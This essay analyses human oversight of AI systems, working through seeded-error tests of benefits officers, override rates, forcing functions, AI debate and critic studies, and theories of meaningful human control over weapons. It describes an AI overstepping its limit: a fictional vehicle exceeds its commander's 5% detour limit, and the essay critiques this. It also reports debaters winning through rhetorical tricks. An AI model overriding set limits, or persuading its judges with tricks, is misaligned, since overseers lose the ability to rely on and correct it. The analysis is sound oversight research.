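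Adding scores makes sense for things that can replace one another, such as two sources of the same information, but not for steps that must all succeed. Multiplying these scores would also be wrong, because an operator can stop an attack without an audit log. The scores are also ratings of public documents, not measured chances of success. Three copies of a language model applied the scoring rules and agreed closely, but this shows only that the rules are clear.

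It also matters whose control the score describes, because one office may understand the weapon while another operates it. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes an earlier model for automated driving that assesses how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. An overseer's score should likewise depend on what she can do rather than on what her organisation knows.

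### Planting known mistakes

A seeded error is a known mistake that a tester places among real cases to measure how often overseers catch it. Suppose the agency takes 60 claims that it should pay and attaches a recommendation to refuse each of them. It gives officers enough time to read the files, and they recognise 42 of the errors. This rate, 70%, is an estimate of the factor "judged correctly".

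With a sample of only 60 errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from roughly 57% to 80%. An interval calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95% of such tests. If the other factors are exactly as above, officers stop between 26% and 37% of all errors. Halving the interval's width would take about 240 seeded errors.

Next, the agency hides 60 similar errors in ordinary work. If the other estimates are right, officers stop only about 20 of them (60 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8). The same officers recognised 42 when they had time, so more training wouldn't close the gap. The agency can check whether an officer opened the relevant page and whether her supervisors let her override stand, but she may have opened the page without reading it.

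Neither test covers availability, because the testers put the evidence in the file themselves. To test availability, the agency would have to mail in an invented claim with a doctor's letter and check whether the mailroom scans the letter. In every test, someone must also remove the seeded errors before they cause a real claimant to be refused.

A comprehension test is cheaper than seeding errors. The agency could ask the officer what the 0.82 means, or what the system would recommend if the file changed. But people who saw the formula for apartment prices were the best at predicting the model's output, and they still corrected its large mistake less than others did. A comprehension test can find officers who don't understand the system, but it can't replace seeded errors.

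Asking officers how confident they feel is even less useful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch an agent's errors. Testers therefore also need to plant mistakes in the agent's intermediate steps.

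Officers who expect a test will probably behave differently. They may read more slowly, override more often or look for the kind of mistake that testers tend to plant. In *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, the tester adds one known error to verified material, then compares how the AI responds to a neutral instruction and to an explicit request to audit. An agency could test its officers the same way. If they catch 42 of 60 errors when asked to look for mistakes and 25 when asked only to process claims, the lower figure is the better guide to their routine work.

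Testing also changes how common errors are. People who searched cluttered images missed far more tools when the tools were rare, so a batch in which half the recommendations are wrong will make officers look better at catching errors than they are. In an office with 60 real errors among 1,200 claims a day, planting 60 more on one day would nearly double the error rate. Planting one a day would barely change the rate, but it would take about three months to plant all 60.

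The hardest part of the test is choosing realistic errors. Testers can plant only mistakes they have thought of, and a wrong date is easier to catch than a missing exception for illness. Past mistakes found on appeal are a better source, though they leave out mistakes in cases where the claimant never appealed.

### What override rates leave out

Many organisations already know how often their overseers override the system. The rate depends on three quantities:

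override rate = qc + (1 − q)f

Here q is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong recommendations that officers override, and f is the share of right ones that they override. The override rate alone isn't enough to work out all three. Suppose officers in two offices never override a right recommendation. In the first office, 5% of recommendations are wrong and officers override 32% of them. In the second, 1.6% are wrong and officers override them all. Both offices have an override rate of 1.6%, but if each handles 1,200 claims a day, about 41 errors a day get through in the first and none in the second.

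So a low override rate alone proves nothing, and a falling one may mean either that the system is improving or that officers have stopped checking its recommendations. A high rate isn't reassuring either, because an officer who overrides 60 of the 1,200 recommendations at random corrects about three errors and introduces 57.

Seeded errors give an estimate of c, but somebody has to reread approved claims to estimate how many mistakes remain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for this reason. In the office that misses 41 errors a day, an expert who rereads 200 random approvals should find about seven. If she finds none, there may still be errors in the approvals she didn't read. A rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the error rate at three divided by the sample size, here 1.5%, or about 18 errors a day.

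The agency should also compare these results with decisions people make without the AI. If officers catch 42 of 60 errors, the other 18 may have been hard cases, or the recommendation may have misled the officers. Giving the same files to similar officers without a recommendation helps distinguish these explanations. Green and Chen made this kind of comparison in 2019 with pretrial case files, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Adding an algorithmic risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

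### Deciding before seeing the answer

If the recommendation misleads people, one remedy is to make them think before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

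Some participants had no AI, and others saw its suggestion with an explanation straight away. The other three designs used interruptions that psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. One asked participants to decide before seeing the suggestion, another showed it only on request, and the third imposed a 30-second wait.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing function |
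|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions more than tripled the share of people who got the answer right when the AI was wrong. But people who used them still did much worse than people who had never seen the AI's suggestion. Accuracy over all the questions hardly changed, which implies that the forcing functions also reduced accuracy somewhat when the AI was right. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to follow a wrong recommendation than to reject a right one.

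Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing functions, so their experiment supports interrupting people, but not the more specific claim that having them decide first works best. Participants also tended to like and trust the AI less where they did better against its mistakes, so an agency that chooses software based on staff preferences might choose a version without this protection.

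The effect doesn't appear in every study. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Much of the research on oversight also uses artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, so a benefits agency would have to run its own trial.

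Having officers decide before they see the system's recommendation would also require giving them more time. Reading the file without the system's help takes 25 minutes. An officer who still has only three will record a guess based on the first six pages and then compare it with the recommendation.

### Changing the screen and the job

Better-designed screens can make a file easier to read. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. An explanation that quotes the doctor's letter and links to page 41 might meet that condition, because the officer can check it in seconds. A fluent summary without page numbers wouldn't, because she would have to read the file to check it. But links help her check only the evidence that the system cites.

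In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, groups of three specialists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes, concentrate on borderline cases, or pick answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Picking enjoyable answers may keep people motivated, but there is little reason to expect the AI's errors to be among them.

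Participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI decides, a meaningful contribution to the process and contact with other overseers. They then designed interfaces on paper. Only a trial with deliberately planted errors could show whether these designs would help overseers catch more mistakes.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends changes to the overseer's job. Training should include cases in which the system is known to be wrong, overriding the system should not harm an overseer's career, and overseers should give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. If an officer must write a paragraph to override but only click once to approve, approval is easier whatever the file contains. Requiring reasons for both removes that incentive. These recommendations are plausible, but the paper reports no measurements of their effects.

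### Sampling and independent experts

An office that can't read every file can still buy a system that makes good use of its readers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a target of 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. In an office with 1,200 claims a day, that difference would be about 115 files, or the full-time work of eight officers. A buyer who compared only the systems' accuracy would be unlikely to notice it.

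The agency could also send some claims to an independent expert. If she has the same chances as the officer at each step, each of them stops 33.6% of errors when the evidence is in the record. If their failures are independent, at least one of them stops 56% of those errors, or 53% of all errors, including those where the record is incomplete.

The gain from an outside expert depends on her independence, as with the two checks of a face match. If she also has three minutes and starts on page 1, she will stop on page 6 and add nothing. She is more valuable when she has an afternoon, reads the original file and reports to someone other than the officer's supervisors. For example, the outside doctor who overturned Cigna's refusal of a vitamin D test read the patient's medical record. Such experts can read few files, so the random readings of unflagged files are a sensible use of their time.

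### Two AIs arguing

A second AI could help when an overseer can't read or understand the evidence herself. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. The hope is that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with judges who answered questions about science-fiction stories without seeing the text. Two copies of a model that could read the story argued for opposite answers. They could quote it, and software marked each quotation that matched the text exactly. For comparison, some judges heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

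Later experiments dropped the hidden text. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of their 507 participants to start with a false belief about the topic.

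| Accuracy of human judges | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, compared with unaided judges | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges with mainstream views, before and after | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, before and after | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate did better than a single adviser each time, but the comparison may overstate debate's advantage. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that forcing a single adviser to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse can make it artificially weak. For example, a benefits system that is right 95% of the time is a better adviser than one that is wrong half the time.

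The 88% in Khan's experiment is close to the 89% that people scored on similar questions in earlier research when they could read the text. Carro's participants ended at 57.6%, not far above guessing. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but verified quotations probably explain part of the gap. Khan and colleagues limit their result to debaters who can supply verified evidence. Without it, they note, the dishonest side could invent a story in which its answer is correct, and a judge who can't see the text could not tell.

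Several judges can do better than one. Carro and colleagues combined individual judgments after a debate, weighting each vote by the judge's confidence, and groups reached 65.3% accuracy. Letting people discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy. An agency that asks several people about a claim should therefore probably collect their answers before they discuss it.

Debaters can also win for bad reasons. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Only 30% of participants could tell which side had used one.

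Liu and colleagues rewrote only the speeches of the side that used the trick and left its opponent's unchanged. The opponent therefore could not point out the fallacy, as a debate is supposed to allow. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, but each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so part of this difference could come from the stories. Participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is only a correlation, but it is a more useful clue for designers than the speaking order, and it fits the success of verified quotations.

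### Whether a critic restores access

In a simpler arrangement than a full debate, one AI gives an answer and another, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. Elasky and colleagues tested this with AI judges on programming and logic problems, in five pairings of stronger and weaker models. The critic helped in three pairings, cutting the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

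In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judge also checked much less for itself once it had the critic's view, which it treated as evidence rather than a claim to verify. Five pairings of AI models are weak evidence about people, but a busy officer could easily do the same.

In the benefits office, a critic that searches each file for reasons to pay could improve oversight or make it worse, depending on whether the officer keeps reading the files herself. Suppose the critic finds the decisive page half the time, independently of whether she would have found it. If she keeps reading as before, she sees the page in 80% of cases instead of 60% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), and the share of errors she stops rises from 32% to 43%. If she relies on the critic alone, she sees the page in only 50% of cases, and the share falls to 27%.

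When the critic shows her page 41, it restores her access, because she can read the letter, apply the exception for illness and judge the case without relying on either system's conclusion. When it only flags the refusal as probably wrong, or cites evidence she can't understand, she has to decide which system to trust, and she now depends on the critic. Although this doesn't give her access, it may still be an improvement if the critic is good and fails on different cases from the first system.

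Two systems may well fail on the same cases. Khan's and Carro's debaters were copies of one model, which are likely to share blind spots. Also, neither side can quote a letter that the mailroom never scanned. Making the systems cooperate could make a shared mistake even harder to notice. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had AI advisers work through their disagreement instead of debating. This helped the weakest AI judge by 6.3% on average and slightly hurt the stronger ones, perhaps because the stronger judges could learn from the conflict. A person who sees only the agreed answer also isn't warned that the advisers once disagreed.

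The agency can test which of these is happening by planting errors that the critic misses. If officers still catch about as many of these errors as they did before they had the critic, they are using the critic as a guide to the file. If they catch almost none, they are trusting the critic instead of checking the first system themselves.

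## How much understanding a control standard should demand

Tests with seeded errors can show that officers stop a third of the system's mistakes, but not whether people who stop so few should be doing the job, or whether an officer's ignorance matters if somebody else understands the system. Those answers depend on what a control standard is for. Writers on the subject hold at least five positions, which differ over who must understand what, and when.

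### Understanding by the person who decides

The most demanding position is that whoever makes a decision must understand that particular decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, defend a version of it for weapons. They derive it from three roles that they think humans must always keep:

- Fail-safe actor: she prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or doing them excessive harm.
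- Accountability attractor: her part in the attack makes it possible to hold somebody criminally responsible if the weapon breaks the law.
- Moral agency enactor: she ensures that a moral agent, and not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

The fail-safe role matters because machines make different mistakes from people. Testers have made image-recognition software mistake a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle. A weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers on average may therefore still make some that any soldier would notice.

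Accountability also requires understanding because a war crime normally involves intent or knowledge. A commander who couldn't have foreseen what the weapon did therefore has a defence. The programmers and manufacturers may have one too, in which case nobody is guilty. Amoroso and Tamburrini don't think the state can solve this by paying compensation regardless of fault, because compensation repairs a loss but doesn't condemn the act as a conviction does.

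Their default rule is that a human selects every target, either unaided or from options that a program suggests. States would have to agree on any exception. For example, an operator might only approve the program's choice in a planned attack, after confirming that nothing relevant has changed, or only be able to veto the actions of a system that shoots down missiles. Designers would also have to give operators understandable information about how the machine processes data and why it proposes a target. If the same default applied to benefits decisions, having the officer only approve or reject a finished recommendation would already require an exception.

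Wood (2026, *Ethics and Information Technology*) argues that some readings of meaningful human control are a "ban in disguise". If the standard requires direct human control over individual attacks, it outlaws missile defences that armed forces have used for decades, and perhaps ordinary weapons that scatter several warheads over an area. A condition for permissible use should separate responsible uses from reckless ones, so a reading that forbids both is a poor one. Wood still thinks people should arguably have meaningful control over every system they use, but he thinks they can establish it before the system starts.

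Amoroso and Tamburrini can reply that their exceptions cover missile defences, but states would have to agree to those exceptions. Judging by the UN talks, that could take many years. Still, armed forces as well as campaigners can have reason to share their caution. An early version of the British Brimstone missile could only search for targets by itself, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had the missile modified so that a person could select the target with a laser.

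### Understanding somewhere in the design or use

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions, neither of which requires the user herself to understand each decision. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand, or be able to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

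If illness is a good reason to pay somebody who resigned, a benefits system that satisfies tracking will change its recommendation when the file shows that he was ill. A rule requiring an officer to press a button does not ensure this, because she could press "approve" on every claim while the system's recommendations reflected nothing she cared about. Yet a well-designed system could serve her purposes without her pressing anything. The position also covers designers, who may influence thousands of decisions that no officer looks at closely.

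As worded, the tracing condition doesn't require knowledge at the moment of use. Philosophers often explain tracing with the example of a drunk driver. He can't control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Similarly, an engineer who knew in March that the system handles illness badly could be answerable for a wrong refusal in November.

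But the driver knew enough beforehand to prevent the crash by leaving his keys at home. The engineer doesn't know in March that this particular man will be ill. What she knows can justify a general precaution, such as sending claims that involve illness to a specialist, and can help establish who is to blame. But it can't correct the refusal of his claim unless a person or the system takes account of his illness in November. So the less anybody knows at the moment of use, the more control depends on tracking. The phrase "in a position to understand" has the same weakness as "can be understood" in the UN talks, since an engineer who has a test report but hasn't read it might satisfy it.

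Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because they can't follow the reasoning that international law requires or adapt to every morally relevant feature of their surroundings. Wood objects that the law requires this of people, not weapons. He gives the example of setting his thermostat to 72°F. If he has a visitor with a medical condition who will fall ill in a cold room, he has a moral reason to turn up the heating, but the thermostat doesn't respond to that reason. He still controls the thermostat, but has forgotten about his visitor. Similarly, someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle but uses it with gross negligence.

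These examples show that control in the ordinary sense doesn't require tracking. It is less clear that they show the same for *meaningful* control. Campaigners added the adjective because the ordinary sense excludes so little. The shooter's control over his rifle does nothing to protect the people beneath the falling bullets. Wood would protect them through other rules, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, so part of the disagreement is about how much protection the control standard should provide by itself.

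Wood does require competence, meaning that the user must know a machine well enough to foresee what it will do and restrict it accordingly. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can't tell tanks from bulldozers. A competent user keeps it away from building sites, or launches it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out on their machines. Wood calls a system that carries out its user's considered purpose "will-extending". He excludes weapons that keep learning after launch, because their users can't rely on what they knew beforehand.

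Wood is more worried about software that gives a recommendation before the human has thought about the question. He calls such a system "will-offloading" if people defer to it, even though it cannot act by itself. A benefits tool that only recommends could therefore leave people with less control than a weapon that attacks without approval. The experiments in which people followed wrong advice make this plausible, though he accepts that design and training affect whether it happens.

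### Knowledge spread across an organisation

Wood's competent user has to know both the weapon and the place where it will operate. In a large organisation, one person often knows the weapon and another knows the place. Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, therefore argues that control is normally "distributed". She makes this argument in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post that doesn't represent the ICRC's position.

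She describes a routine mission in which the pilot of an F-16 bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians, the recommended weapons, the aim point and the weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already checked the target. The pilot flies to within range, the computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the bomb steers itself by satellite. The pilot typically never sees the compound and makes no legal assessment of the attack. In an unplanned attack, the pilot may not even know what kind of target it is.

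If the standard requires the person who releases a weapon to understand the attack, this ordinary mission with a human in the cockpit might fail it. Ekelhof thinks it may be more useful to ask how the military organisation ensures control over its critical targeting decisions. She warns that new rules could weaken existing law if they are based on a misunderstanding of how armed forces work. Amoroso and Tamburrini could accept much of this, because people chose the compound and the pilot only carried out their choice.

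An organisation can hold knowledge without using it, as the American military did with the analyst's note about Minab. The position must therefore also require that the relevant pieces of knowledge reach somebody who can still stop the attack. In Ekelhof's mission they reach such a person, because the checks come before the target is approved.

Even if planners understand the situation, the facts can change before the weapon strikes. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this objection to a Dutch government proposal that located human control in the planning of an attack. Planning may be enough for a fixed compound, but it helps much less with targets that appear unexpectedly. The Israeli Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars, which gives an enemy time to move a mobile radar next to a school.

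### Command given in advance

One person can also do the thinking beforehand, which separates understanding from the moment of use. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander authorises what a system may do later, when events will be too fast or too slow for human attention. Devitt takes the idea from advance care directives, in which patients record the treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

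Devitt thinks a commander's signature makes them responsible only if they are free from coercion and manipulation, know the likely outcomes and can direct the system. This includes understanding the system's logic and the conditions in which it halts, and being able to reason about probabilities. Commanders would train in simulations that run at a human pace, slowing down a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds and speeding up a long undersea patrol. On this account, a commander who received only part of the information, selected to suit somebody's agenda, would not be morally responsible for the result.

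Devitt herself raises a serious objection. A good deal of evidence indicates that advance care directives often make no difference to the outcomes that matter. Decisions near the end of life change quickly with a patient's condition, and it is very hard to discuss every situation in enough depth. War is at least as unpredictable. She replies that people can limit a machine to functions they can plan for, and that the machine will keep to the agreement. That consistency is an advantage only if the limits also keep the machine out of situations nobody foresaw.

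Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase for something looser. They start from "mission command", a military practice in which a commander states the purpose, limits and desired result, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. Devitt's directive authorises well-defined actions, whereas Hepworth and colleagues would delegate authority to a machine within the commander's intent. The commander must first understand the machine's "performance envelope", the range of conditions in which it performs reliably. Accountability would come from the controls and norms of the whole unit rather than from one operator's ability to intervene.

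They illustrate this with a fictional unmanned vehicle that takes an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander compares three routes, chooses one and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves this when contact returns.

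The 5% limit applied only until the vehicle's software calculated that the commander's purpose justified exceeding it. Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as a success, and a good human driver might have done the same. The result is harmless in this story, but if a weapon treated its limits in the same way, a person who had understood those limits could no longer rely on them, and that reliance is what makes advance control attractive.

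### When an AI agent does the interpreting

Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that AI agents built on large language models move initiative and interpretation from people to machines. Her main example is data fusion, which combines drone video, radar, intercepted messages and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. Suppose a commander says that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and asks which one. The agent divides this task into steps and decides which sensors to consult, how much confidence is enough and when to ask a human. With earlier software, developers had to set such goals and thresholds in advance. The agent also remembers earlier events, so it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to the commander.

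Davidovic proposes, as a modest minimum, that human judgment must form part of the explanation for an outcome. She compares a commander who gives final approval with a prosecutor who relies on a police officer's evidence. The officer reports that the suspect owns the right type of gun and that witnesses saw someone like him nearby, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the officer's selection of evidence is the main explanation for the wrongful charge.

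This is a particular problem for the view that knowledge can be spread across an organisation. The F-16 pilot can reasonably rely on the analysts and lawyers because they have exercised judgment about the target. If an agent replaces the analysts, the pilot acts as before but no longer has any human judgment from that stage to rely on.

A critic could answer that the prosecutor would have caught the mistake by looking through the police file. Davidovic thinks nobody could check a battlefield agent this way in real time, because it processes too much data. The overseer would need another AI system, and would then be judging whether the agents were working properly instead of whether the hostage was in the truck. Davidovic's answer is persuasive for a battlefield, but less so for a benefits office, where an officer given 25 minutes could read the whole file.

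It is also unclear how widely armed forces use such agents. Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, a well-known American product for combining sensor data, relies on one. She considers a ban unrealistic and proposes better testing, limits on how far human judgment may be from the outcome, and control software with some parts that no language model interprets. Such software could have made the 5% limit binding in the story of the wounded soldier. But a fixed limit can also do harm, since the vehicle would then have waited at the fallen tree with a dying man on board.

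### Reliability in place of understanding

The philosopher Alex John London questions whether anyone needs to understand how a system works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that the treatments worked justified prescribing them. Medicine also has a long record of convincing theories that turned out to be wrong. London therefore thinks it is a mistake to prefer a system that people can explain over a more accurate one they can't. Wood cites Fritz (2024), who similarly defends deferring to highly reliable decision-support systems.

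But a doctor who prescribes lithium knows the dose, the side effects, which patients shouldn't take it and how to monitor their blood. Trials can replace knowledge of the mechanism, but somebody still has to know when the treatment fails. London accepts something like this, since he would restrict AI systems to the specific tasks people have tested them for.

An average error rate doesn't provide that knowledge. Suppose the benefits system gets 1% of its 1,200 daily claims wrong, or 12 a day. If 60 of the claims involve illness and the system gets 10% of those wrong, they account for six of the 12 errors. The error rate for all other claims is about 0.5%. The equivalent of a medicine's label would warn the agency not to use the system for claims involving illness.

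Proving reliability also takes many cases. By the rule of thumb that divides three by the sample size, an agency would have to check 3,000 of these claims without finding a mistake to show an error rate below one in a thousand. This is feasible, because 3,000 claims is 50 days' worth. Three thousand realistic tests of a weapon would be much harder to arrange, and an enemy would adapt to whatever the weapon did. The argument from medicine is therefore strongest where the task is stable and common, and where somebody can eventually find out the right answer.

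Another objection is that people deserve a reason for a decision against them. A claimant can't decline a refusal the way a patient can decline lithium. But an official who knows the rules can give a reason without knowing how the software reached its result. Killing is a harder case because, on Amoroso and Tamburrini's view, a person should decide whether someone lives or dies, however reliable the system is.

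### Oversight as false assurance

All these positions assume that a control standard at least does no harm. Ben Green disputes that in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded from the research on human judgment that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them. The policies then make a flawed system seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff.

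Devitt calls a soldier in that situation a "cooked apple". He is sane and means well, but his role in the decision has shrunk so much that he doesn't know what is happening and can't affect it. She holds that he isn't responsible for the outcome, although he may well get the blame.

Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. It would then have to open its case to public review and win democratic approval before going ahead. Davidovic reaches a similar view about the battlefield. She calls nominal human sign-off there "window-dressing" that distracts people from measures that might work.

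A check that stops only 32% of wrong refusals still helps some claimants, but whether it is better than no check for claimants as a group depends on what the agency would have done otherwise. Suppose the agency's staff wrongly refused 20 people a day before it used any software. The agency then adopts a system that wrongly recommends refusal for 60 people a day, and reassures the legislature that officers will check every case. The officers stop about 19 of these errors, which leaves 41. If the legislature accepted the system because of the promised checks, the policy of checking has roughly doubled the number of people wrongly refused.

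The proposal could also slow the adoption of systems that are better than the staff they assist. Few offices have had to prove that their unaided staff make good decisions, so it would be unfair to demand perfection only from the software. Green's requirement needn't be that strict, because the agency could meet it by comparing decisions made with and without the system and by planting errors to test its officers. Citizens would have to judge this evidence, and they too may lack the time or expertise, though a result such as "officers caught 20 of 60 planted errors" is much easier to judge than the system itself.

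### A complete file and a new recruit

Suppose the agency gives a new recruit the claim of the man who resigned because of illness. She has the complete file, a whole afternoon and the power to overrule the system. She reads the doctor's letter but doesn't know that the rules make an exception for illness, so she approves the refusal. The agency's lawyers know about the exception. The provider's engineers know that the system is right on 99% of all claims but wrong on one in ten that involve illness. Nobody has told the recruit about the exception or the system's error rate on claims like this one.

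| What the standard requires | Result in this case | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| The person who decides understands the decision | Not met, because she doesn't know the decisive rule | An officer who knows benefits law |
| Tracking and tracing | The engineers satisfy tracing, but the recommendation didn't track his illness | A system that responds properly to illness |
| Knowledge spread across the organisation, or command in advance | Not met, if the knowledge has to reach the decision or shape the instructions | A standing order to refer such claims to a lawyer |
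| Proven reliability | Perhaps met on average, but not for claims involving illness | Tests that show few errors on these claims |
| Proof from the institution | Not met, because the agency has no evidence that recruits catch such errors | A tested safeguard and public approval |

The agency falls short under all five positions, but the repairs they require differ, so an agency that makes one repair may still fail the other tests. Replacing the recruit with a specialist, without changing the system, would satisfy the demand for understanding by the person who decides. Green would still ask for evidence that the specialist catches the system's errors. That is reasonable, because even very experienced radiologists usually gave the wrong rating when an AI suggested it.

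Suppose the agency keeps the recruit, and the provider repairs the system so that it is wrong on only one in a thousand claims involving illness. Under London's argument, she could probably approve its recommendations, or the agency could dispense with her approval. The system now tracks illness well and the engineers still understand it, so tracking and tracing are largely satisfied too. The agency might also meet Green's test if it stops presenting the recruit as a safeguard. But if Amoroso and Tamburrini's three roles apply to benefits as well as weapons, the arrangement still fails, because she can't recognise the claims the system gets wrong.

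With 60 such claims a day, that error would occur about once every 17 days. To catch it, specialists would have to read a thousand files at 25 minutes each, which would take one officer about 69 working days, even if she never missed anything. That may be too much work if a quick appeal would restore the man's money within a week, but it would be a small burden if the error could lead to an air strike on a school.
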